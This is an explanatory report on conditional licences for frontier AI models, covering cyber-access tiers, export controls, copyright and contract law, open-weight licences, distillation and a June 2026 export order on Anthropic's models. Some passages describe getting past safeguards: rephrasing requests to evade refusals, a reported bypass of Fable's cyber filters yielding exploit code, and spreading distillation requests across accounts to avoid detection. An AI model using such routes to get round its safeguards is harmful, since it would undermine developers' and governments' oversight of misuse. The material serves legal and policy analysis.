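# Conditions attached to licences for access to frontier AI models

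## Licences, conditions and access to models

A licence is permission to do something that the law or another person's rights would otherwise bar. A farmer grants one by letting a neighbour cross a field, and a state grants one by letting a sixteen-year-old drive. Whoever grants a licence can usually attach conditions. The farmer, for example, might let the neighbour cross on foot but not with cattle. Developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or beyond the level of the most advanced ones in use) now offer some of their systems under conditional licences, and governments have begun to influence who gets access and when.

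These terms are especially detailed in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, expanded a programme that lets vetted security professionals use Claude for work that is blocked for everyone else. Anthropic explained in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that a model that helps a security team find and fix a software flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. A conditional licence is meant to give the security team access while keeping the attacker out, which neither a ban nor unrestricted sale would do. Whether it succeeds depends a good deal on who grants it and on what the licensee receives.

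### Who grants a licence, and to whom

The holder of a model can grant a private licence, which rests on contract, on copyright or on control of the servers where the model runs. A government licence is permission that the law requires from a public authority before anyone releases, exports or uses a model. The two are independent, so a company in Munich might have a paid contract with an American developer and still have no access to the model, because the developer lacks an export licence that the US Commerce Department requires.

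The US government routinely licenses sales of AI hardware. The Commerce Department approves sales of advanced chips to named Chinese companies, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its approvals covered nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026. US law on licensing the models themselves is less settled. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers who join it can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) disclaims any authority for a mandatory licensing requirement. According to an analysis at Just Security, the President could not lawfully have created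 one without an existing statute (the order cites none) or a new law from Congress. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that several bipartisan proposals for mandatory rules were before Congress in late November 2026, but none had become law.

The clearest American proposal for a government licence is still only an outline. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would decide whether AI companies valued at $1 billion or more may do business. Smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority for their charters, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Some conditions apply to the models, such as federal approval before high-risk systems are released, and others apply to the company, such as a union seat on the board.

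A developer owns its model, so it needs a licence to release it only where the state requires one. Business customers mostly deal with private licences, which can have demanding entry requirements. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a penetration-testing firm (one that clients pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses) that wants permission for offensive work must attest to background checks on staff and controls on outbound network traffic. It must also supply evidence of standing, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for a catalogued software flaw. An individual researcher can qualify with a government photo ID and a description of the work, but only for the lowest of the programme's three tiers.

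Foreign users are in a weak position because a contract with the developer does not protect them against the developer's government. In June 2026, for example, a US Commerce Department order affected Anthropic's customers abroad by barring foreign nationals from two of its models.

Governments can also be licensees. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, reported that OpenAI was opening its cyber programme to vetted public agencies, from federal departments to local offices, and offering them versions of its models with fewer guardrails. Agencies do not always accept a developer's terms. When Anthropic tried to keep limits on military use of Claude, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a response unavailable to any other customer. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) traces the designation directly to those limits, and Anthropic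 has fought it in court.

### Weights and API access

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, alter it and copy it again without the developer's involvement. With access through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the provider's servers, and the customer has an account through which their software sends requests to it.

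Companies often want a model's weights for privacy, because their prompts and data then never leave their own machines. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's briefing for such companies, notes that the business deploying the model then becomes responsible for monitoring, access controls and safeguards. The developer cannot see how the model is used. If it learns of a breach some other way, it can end the licence and perhaps sue, but it cannot get the weights back.

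Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the use restrictions of 30 developers, 12 of which had published the weights of their flagship models. He judged enforceability a major weakness, especially for those 12. When he wrote, no enforcement action under the Responsible AI Licenses, a family of model licences that include use restrictions, had been legally tested, and few people were paid to enforce them. He also thought that such terms deter some misuse even without enforcement, because most companies and users are not bad actors. That is probably right, but it offers little reassurance about the few who are.

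An API provider has far more control. It can inspect a request, refuse it, slow an account down or close it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives figures from a test in which Anthropic put one model, Claude Opus 5.5, through ten challenges that call for planning and executing a multistage cyber operation. The model had five attempts at each, under the safeguards that different customers would face:

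| Customer's access | Attempts that the safeguards blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No place in the programme | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access (protecting one's own systems) | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access (authorised simulated attacks) | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model was the same in every row, and only the permission changed. A developer that published the weights could not distinguish between users in this way, because everyone with the file would have the same model. The Defense Access tier does not license simulated attacks, yet there were four successes under it, so the restriction appears to be slightly imperfect. These figures also come from the developer's own assessment of its safeguards.

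An API provider also does not automatically see what its customers do, so it has to secure that visibility in the terms of the licence. Some customers negotiate "zero data retention", which means the provider keeps no record of prompts and answers, and others reach the model through an intermediary's platform. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released a more permissive model for security work in April 2026, it warned that access might be limited in both situations. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its cyber programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models.

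A company can also rent an open-weight model from a firm that hosts it on its own servers. The customer then has API access, but the host, not the developer, operates the controls. The developer's terms apply to the customer only if the host passes them on. A flow-down clause requires the host, as licensee, to impose the same terms on anyone it supplies.

According to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026), frontier models usually need hardware on the scale of a data centre, so someone who stole a model's weights would need the resources of a large corporation or a state to run it. But hostile states are among the actors governments fear most, and openly available models keep improving while needing much less hardware.

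### Use, working and publication conditions

A condition, in the strict sense, is a term on which the permission itself depends. If the licensee breaks it, the permission ends.

A use condition limits who may use the licensed thing, for what purpose, where, or with which functions. For example, a driving licence may be valid only while the driver wears glasses. Anthropic's programme has many such conditions. A team with Red Team Access may have at most 75 approved users, may test only systems whose owners have authorised the test, and may not deploy ransomware. Anthropic has grounds to remove a security firm that uses its access to serve clients without separate approval.

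A working condition obliges the licensee to use the licensed thing or supply it to others. The name comes from patent law, where an owner may have a duty to "work" an invention rather than leave it unused. Similarly, a mobile operator that wins a licence for radio spectrum must often build a network that reaches a set share of the population by a set date, and can lose the spectrum if it fails. The state can pursue a similar end through a compulsory licence, which obliges a right-holder to license someone else, usually for a fee.

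A publication condition requires the licensee to publish information, submit it for review before publication, or withhold it. For example, a family may let a biographer read a dead novelist's letters provided that the family sees the manuscript before the publisher does. This is a publication condition attached to a private licence.

### Rules, promises and pressure

Many duties that resemble licence conditions are general rules that bind every developer within their scope. Since January 1, 2026, for example, California has required every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report on its website. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the civil penalty for a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) at up to $1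 million per violation. A developer that ignores the rule may owe the penalty but loses no permission, because it never needed California's permission to release the model.

A covenant is a promise inside a licence whose breach gives the grantor a contract claim but leaves the permission standing.

Voluntary commitments are harder to classify when a government has asked for them. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but said the government had requested the change. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the go-ahead for the broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework behind such requests is voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen what the Commerce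 Department did to Anthropic.

That is persuasive as a description of how OpenAI behaved, since it held back a product until officials agreed to the launch. But OpenAI held no licence, so the government had no permission to revoke and OpenAI had no formal refusal to appeal. Outsiders also could not check the request against published criteria. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that the administration had still not released the framework, so it was unclear even which models the framework covers. "Commitment under pressure" is the more accurate name. The difference matters in practice because a developer can ask a court to strike down a condition, but a court has much less to examine when the developer has already granted a request.

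### An invented licence

The licence that follows is an invention, meant as a test case for the arguments about real ones. No agency has issued it. A developer may release a model provided that:

- **(U)** its advanced cyber functions go only to vetted defenders;
- **(W)** within 90 days any vetted hospital or utility can buy access at a listed price; and
- **(P)** the developer publishes a summary of its safety tests, and holds back newly found software flaws for 45 days.

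The government grants the licence to the developer. Each term is a condition, so a developer that breaks one loses its permission to release the model.

U is a use condition, close to what Anthropic already does by choice. The main difference is that a developer under U would need the government's consent to go below the required standard, whereas Anthropic can redraw its tiers whenever it likes, as it did in October 2026. The developer would also need a flow-down clause, because resellers and customers are not parties to the licence. U would almost rule out publishing the weights of any model with advanced cyber functions, unless the developer can remove those functions in a way that someone who has the weights cannot undo.

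W would give hospitals something they could insist on, which its nearest real counterparts do not. The June executive order tells the federal cybersecurity agency to facilitate access to tools, including frontier models "where appropriate", for operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities. OpenAI has committed to extending its programme to hospitals and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. W's wording still has gaps. A developer could comply by listing a price that no rural hospital can pay. Vetting could also shut out these hospitals, because even Anthropic's lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login from December 15, 2026, and a small institution may not have it.

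P combines one condition that compels publication with another that delays it. The first largely repeats California's rule, so the main change for a developer already subject to that rule is the penalty, which would be losing permission to release the model rather than a fine. The second delays publication of a software flaw so that the program's maker can repair it before attackers read about it. Software makers would have 45 days to deal with each flaw, however many arrived that month, which would be demanding given the volume. Help Net Security reports that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026.

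## How a developer's licence terms bind its users

A government licence has force because the law forbids the activity without one. A developer's licence has no such prohibition behind it, so the developer has to rely on copyright, contract or its control of the servers.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright and contract give developers much less power than their terms suggest. Their argument has four steps:

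1. A developer can sue for copyright infringement only over something in which it holds copyright, and it probably holds none in a model's weights or outputs.
2. It therefore has to rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it.
3. Even against those people, federal copyright law may override some of the terms.
4. Trade secret law, computer-access law and other civil claims do not make up the difference.

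They conclude that most such terms would be hard to enforce in court, especially bans on building competing models, though they expect some narrowly written limits on harmful use to survive. In 2025 they knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction over its terms, so their argument is partly a prediction of how judges would rule.

### Conditions and covenants in court

Copyright would be a developer's best basis for enforcing its licence terms, because it binds people who never agreed to them. Copying a protected work without permission is generally infringement, and a licence gives that permission. A user who breaks a condition of the licence loses the permission and can be sued for infringement, whereas breaking a covenant (a contractual promise) supports only a contract claim.

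An important case on this distinction involved Robert Jacobsen, who managed a group that wrote free software for programming the chips in model trains. The software's licence let anyone copy and change the code "provided that" they marked their changes and met some other requirements. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing product that contained some of the group's files but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and a description of the changes.

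In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the trial court held that violating the licence was at most a breach of contract and refused a preliminary injunction. The distinction was decisive because courts in that part of the country then presumed irreparable harm from infringement but not from breach of contract. The appeals court set the ruling aside. Hochberg (2008) wrote for the court that "provided that" typically signals a condition under California contract law. She also rejected the argument that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because he gave the software away. The required notices directed users of other products to his project, and some of them might then help improve it.

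A developer probably cannot turn every rule into a condition by writing "provided that" in front of it, given a 2010 case about the online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard, the game's maker, banned bots, and a company called MDY sold one, Glider. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011) sets out the court's test: a licensee infringes only if it exceeds the licence in a way that involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or alter the work. Players who ran Glider did neither, so the ban was a covenant. Running any program copies it into the computer's memory, and the judges did not want software companies to use that fact to turn any conduct they disliked into infringement.

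This would limit AI licences even if weights were copyrightable. Suppose a licence forbids medical advice and a company uses the model to run a symptom checker. The company copies the weights into memory as any permitted user would, so the rule resembles Blizzard's ban on bots. A duty to include the licence with every copy is more likely to be enforceable through copyright, because it concerns distribution. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model, bans removing safety measures, and that ban is also more likely to be enforceable this way, at least where someone removes them by altering the weights. Copyright therefore seems much better suited to rules about copying and changing a model than to rules about what people do with it.

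### Whether weights are copyrightable

US copyright law requires a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a person. It compared prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the machine determines how they are carried out. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but the training process sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that people at the company rarely choose individually. They add that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and that a set of weights is arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

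One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, even though people cannot readily read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler derives object code from text that a programmer wrote, while weights are not derived from any such text. Their reply is good but leaves some room for doubt, because the Copyright Office was writing about outputs rather than weights, and a judge might find enough human choice in how a developer selects data and corrects a model's behaviour. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, agree that weights are less likely than source code to qualify for copyright protection, but note that there is no settled precedent.

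A developer could instead claim copyright in its collection of training data. But US law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged it creatively, and developers gather most of their data automatically. A developer could also argue that the model contains works it owns, but that argument would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models store their works. The software that runs a model is probably copyrightable, but users can run the weights with different software.

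Meta tried to rely on copyright in 2023, when it sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of Llama. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes a more recent response to the uncertainty. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, released OpenMDW 1.1. This licence grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so a user does not need to know which of them exist. That is sensible for a developer that wants to give everything away, but it does not help one that wants to keep some rights, because a licence cannot create rights the developer does not already have.

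### Who has agreed to the terms

A developer can make a contract about a model whether or not it holds copyright in the model, as long as the user agrees. US courts require little to show agreement. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states distinguished three ways of presenting terms online. Users are bound by terms they must click to accept, but not by terms that are only posted on a website. A notice beside a sign-in button falls between the two. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, ChatGPT used a notice of this kind, while Meta required a click from anyone who downloaded Llama from its official page.

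Copies passed on without the licence are a bigger problem. Suppose a researcher accepts Meta's terms, downloads the weights and posts them on another site without the licence. A company then downloads them from that site and uses them for something Meta forbids. Meta may have a claim against the researcher, but it has no contract with the company. The company would need Meta's permission to copy the weights if they were copyrightable, but not otherwise.

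The example is realistic because people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. It also shows the weakness of a flow-down clause. If one licensee carelessly fails to pass on the terms, they don't bind anyone who receives the model after that.

### When federal law overrides a contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and a company would undo that choice if it could restrict their use through its website's terms.

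Courts disagree about when the Copyright Act overrides a claim for breach of contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that an ordinary contract differs from copyright because it binds only the parties to it. Under that approach, contract claims almost always survive. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a stricter view in 2022. Genius, a website where music fans transcribe lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for infringement, and the court held that the Copyright Act ruled out the contract claim too.

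William Alsup, a California trial judge, went further in 2024, in a suit by the social media company X against Bright Data, a firm that collected and sold public posts from X's platform. He held that X's claims would obstruct the aims of federal copyright law. X was using the terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of users to build what he called its "own private copyright system" over posts it did not own.

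A ban on training a competing model with a system's outputs looks much like the claim in Genius, because the developer is trying to control the copying and reuse of text it does not own. Limits on harmful use are easier to defend. A rule against impersonating real people, for example, protects their privacy and reputation, which copyright does not cover. Alsup himself thought state privacy laws would survive his approach. Henderson and Lemley think courts should generally be more willing to enforce such limits, although a vague rule, or one that is really about copying, could still fail. Courts also tend to uphold promises to pay, so a developer that mainly wants money for commercial use would do better to charge a fee than to forbid the use.

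A developer that persuaded a court that its weights are copyrightable would still face the doctrine of copyright misuse, which stops an owner from using its copyright to gain control over things the copyright does not cover. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a copyright because the licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. Several AI companies' bans on competing models have no time limit. The doctrine is a much smaller threat to rules that give the developer no advantage over its competitors, such as a ban on writing malware.

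### What other laws add

Trade secret law is probably a developer's most useful alternative. It can protect weights that a company keeps on its own servers, so an employee who leaked them would risk serious legal consequences. It offers little protection once the company publishes the weights. It also permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions, and courts are divided on whether a contract can prohibit this.

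In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which had once looked like a powerful way to enforce website terms. The Court held that a person with lawful access to a computer does not violate the Act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A customer who pays for a model and uses a deceptive prompt to get a phishing email from it has broken the terms but probably not the Act. The case would be stronger against someone who got around a login. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that the federal law against breaking digital locks applies, and the Copyright Office takes the same view about bypassing a model's guardrails.

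A developer with a valid contract claim might still recover little money. If it disclaims ownership of its model's outputs, it would find it hard to prove what it lost when someone misused them. An injunction would be more useful, but the developer first has to find the user, which is difficult if the model runs on the user's own machine.

Legislation can partly make up for the weak enforceability of licence terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain providers to oblige their licensees to keep hidden labels on AI-generated content working. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the labels, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley treat this as a sign that lawmakers rely too much on private licences. But the Act itself also requires the licensee to stop using the system after revocation, so that duty does not depend on copyright in the weights.

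### Two kinds of open-weight licence

Developers that publish weights mostly choose between a licence with use restrictions and a permissive software licence. The OpenRAIL licence that accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, for example, forbids use of the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Meta's Llama licence includes an acceptable use policy and, as TechTarget notes, restricts commercial use by companies with more than a certain number of users.

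The MIT License grants permission "to deal in the Software without restriction". Its only condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The conditions in section 4 of the Apache License 2.0 apply to redistribution, and include supplying the licence and marking changed files. A clinic that runs an Apache-licensed model to advise patients does not breach them by doing so. Chae and colleagues note that the Apache licence does not expressly prohibit limits on use, but argue that it grants such broad rights, and lists the conditions so completely, that it leaves no basis for a separate use policy.

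The problem affects some popular models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as of January 2026. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of them, and custom licences with use restrictions covered 17.8%. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Most Qwen models have an Apache licence. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy with restrictions, but the policy isn't mentioned in the licence or the Hugging Face documentation. A company that breaks the policy still has its permission under the Apache licence and may never have seen the policy, so Alibaba would struggle to show that the company had broken either a condition or a promise.

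Alibaba could solve this by writing a custom licence, but then it could not properly call the models open source. The Open Source AI Definition, quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025), requires freedom to use a system "for any purpose". Restrictive licences can also put customers off. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that their use restrictions are often hard to interpret and bring legal risk. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put use restrictions on its early models and has since moved to the MIT License. Uncertain terms evidently influence companies with legal departments, although one effect may be that they choose a different model.

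### Enforcement through the servers

A provider of API access can enforce its terms through identity checks, refusals, request filters and account suspensions, without proving to a judge that it owns the model's output or has suffered a loss. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned a developer that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political action committee.

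These controls do not cover everything in the terms. Henderson and Lemley found that models would answer requests for medical, legal and financial advice that the provider's policy restricted. Users can get around some refusals by rephrasing a request, for example by pretending to teach a cybersecurity class. Closer monitoring would catch more violations, but the provider would have to read more of its customers' confidential material.

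The provider also decides for itself whether a user has broken its terms. It can suspend someone under a term that a court would strike down, and most users will not sue to get an account back. This is a particular worry for researchers who test models for faults, because their work often involves provoking the behaviour that the terms forbid. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers over results the companies disliked.

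Courts sometimes limit a company's power to exclude people. LinkedIn tried to stop the analytics firm hiQ from collecting public profiles, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld an order barring LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. But those pages were open to anyone, so the case does little to help a customer who needs an account. Competition law may matter more, because courts are warier of a company that offers access only to those who promise not to compete than of one that simply refuses to deal.

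### Training a rival on a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It lets a developer reproduce some of an expensive model's abilities at much lower cost, without access to its weights. In 2023 Stanford researchers built a small model called Alpaca this way, by training Llama on answers from an OpenAI model. In January 2025 OpenAI and others suggested that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs to train its R1 model, and a member of the Federal Trade Commission later called this unfair competition.

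Many developers forbid users to develop competing models with their models' output. OpenAI's 2023 terms told users not to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had similar rules. Some open-weight licences do the same, according to Cooley. Meta dropped its restriction with Llama 3.1 in 2024 and instead asked developers who use Llama's output to build a new model to put "Llama" at the start of that model's name.

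Suppose a rival laboratory opens an account, collects two million answers and trains a model on them. The provider has no copyright claim, because the answers lack a human author, and OpenAI's terms assign any rights it has in them to the user. The provider does have a contract claim if the laboratory agreed to terms that forbid such training, but a court in New York might well hold that copyright law overrides that claim. A court in Chicago would probably be more receptive, although the laboratory could argue that the ban violates competition law. Trade secret law may not help, because collecting answers to one's own questions is arguably reverse engineering, which trade secret law allows. The hacking statute does not help either if the laboratory used an account it was entitled to use.

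The provider's position is even weaker if the laboratory buys the outputs from someone else, because the laboratory has not agreed to the provider's terms. Users often post outputs online, and terms of use generally allow this.

A provider can enforce its terms on its own servers by limiting how many requests an account makes, looking for the repetitive patterns of large-scale collection of the model's answers and closing the accounts responsible. These measures may well stop a careless laboratory early, but a patient one could spread its requests over many accounts, and closing them would not recover the answers it had already collected.

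A developer might also prefer not to win this kind of case. AI companies train their models on material from other people's websites, and many defend the practice in court as fair use, an exception to copyright. Websites increasingly add "do not train" clauses to their terms. A ruling that a ban on training binds anyone who uses a service would protect the developer's outputs but also strengthen those clauses against the developer.

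## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law, rather than copyright or contract, to restrict access to Anthropic's two newest models. That law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or reveals it to foreigners, but the order cut off access for everyone, including Americans. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had made several commitments. No court decided whether the department had the power to issue it.

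### From release to withdrawal

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. The export order that followed was a surprise, and the Center for American Progress calls it a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. But the disclaimer begins "Nothing in this section", so it only rules out reading that one section of the executive order as creating a licensing power. Commerce relied on export laws that Congress had already passed, which the disclaimer did not affect.

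Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it now needed a licence to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

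The order was an is-informed letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately and are normally confidential. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was broader than any previously known, covering everyone in the world who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

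Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials expected and wanted this. They had already asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release, and one official said the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. The argument is plausible, because a government that wants time to repair its defences gains little by shutting out only foreigners.

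On June 26, Lutnick allowed a limited group to use Mythos again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and agencies, listed in an annex to his letter, could use it without an export licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter did not mention Fable, so for the next few days some customers could use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but nobody could use the more heavily protected Fable. Commerce evidently trusted a list of approved users more than Anthropic's filters.

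Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes him as saying that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the administration had said it was not imposing any approval requirement.

### The reported bypass

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's cyber safeguards. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered.

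Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the account of the government's position given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic describes a much smaller finding. It says the researchers prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so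 that a user who gets slightly past them still obtains nothing dangerous. It says the Amazon technique got past only this safety margin.

The comparison with other models is the best evidence either side has published, and it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what the Amazon researchers asked for, not what a more determined attacker could have obtained with the same method.

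Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own specialists thought highly of safeguards the department had treated as inadequate.

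Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches to export controls. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government asks whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive capability is enough to justify control, even if other tools also provide it. Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental-risk approach. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the capability-based approach too easily, because a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why Commerce acted against Anthropic alone. If the capability in the Amazon report was enough to justify control, GPT-5.5 should have needed a licence as well.

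Another possible explanation for the order is US concern about Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor had reported concern that Anthropic had released the model to partners with close Chinese links, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. This would explain an order about foreign nationals better than the bypass does, since the bypass worked equally well for an American. But the evidence is thin. Hoefer notes that only one source supported a related report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

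### Promises with a threat attached

Lutnick's letter of June 30 recorded what Anthropic had agreed to do. According to reports by DW and by LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), both of which relay Reuters, the company would:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models; and
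- tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic's own list, published the same day, is more detailed. Anthropic will give designated agencies early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. Its staff will work beside the government's testers. It will notify officials of significant bypasses and misuse, and send them its threat reports before publishing them. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

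Lutnick's letter of June 26, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, reserved a right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change". LB.ua reports that under his June 30 letter, Commerce may reconsider and may reimpose the licence requirement not only if circumstances change but also if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments.

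Anthropic has needed no permission to serve foreign users since June 30, so the return has no conditions in the strict sense, although *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, says, "The return has conditions." If the company failed to report an attack, its customers' access would stay lawful until Lutnick sent another letter.

In substance, though, the commitments are very close to conditions. Lutnick could send that letter at any time, and Anthropic would have to obey it immediately. The government would not have to sue over the broken promise or prove a loss, as it would with a covenant. Anthropic therefore has much the same reason to keep its commitments as a licensee who could lose a licence.

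Anthropic has less security than an ordinary licensee, such as a driver, because it could keep every promise and still face a new order if circumstances changed. Nobody has said publicly which circumstances would count. It's also unclear which promises Lutnick had in mind. Anthropic describes its published list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so cutting the computing power it gives to government researchers might or might not count as breaking a promise. The promises also cover future models, which the June 12 letter did not.

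### Exports, releases and answers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main power over exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Under those rules, sending or taking an item out of the United States counts as exporting it.

A company can also export controlled technology or source code by releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The rules treat this release, called a deemed export, as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A release, broadly, is an act that reveals the technology to someone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS narrowed the concept in 2016 by explaining that a brief look at an item is not necessarily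 a release and that potential access alone is not one.

If a Canadian who works for Anthropic in San Francisco opens the files that contain Fable's weights, that is probably a release, and so a deemed export to Canada. Sending a copy of the weights to a Canadian in Toronto is an ordinary export. If a Canadian in Toronto instead asks Fable to summarise a contract, Anthropic sends her the summary, but the weights stay on its servers and she learns nothing about how the model works.

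Nearly all of Fable's foreign users were in the same position as the third Canadian. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and using a model through an API looks much the same. According to the Harvard Law Review, calling such an exchange a release is a considerable stretch.

Commerce could answer that access allows distillation, and so might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the rules leave out of the definition of a deemed export even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The comparison works well for users inside the United States but is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. The better argument for users abroad is that Anthropic never sent the model.

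Anthropic might also have cited an exception for software that is widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review calls this plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the main argument. If users never receive the software, it is hard to see how Anthropic has distributed it widely.

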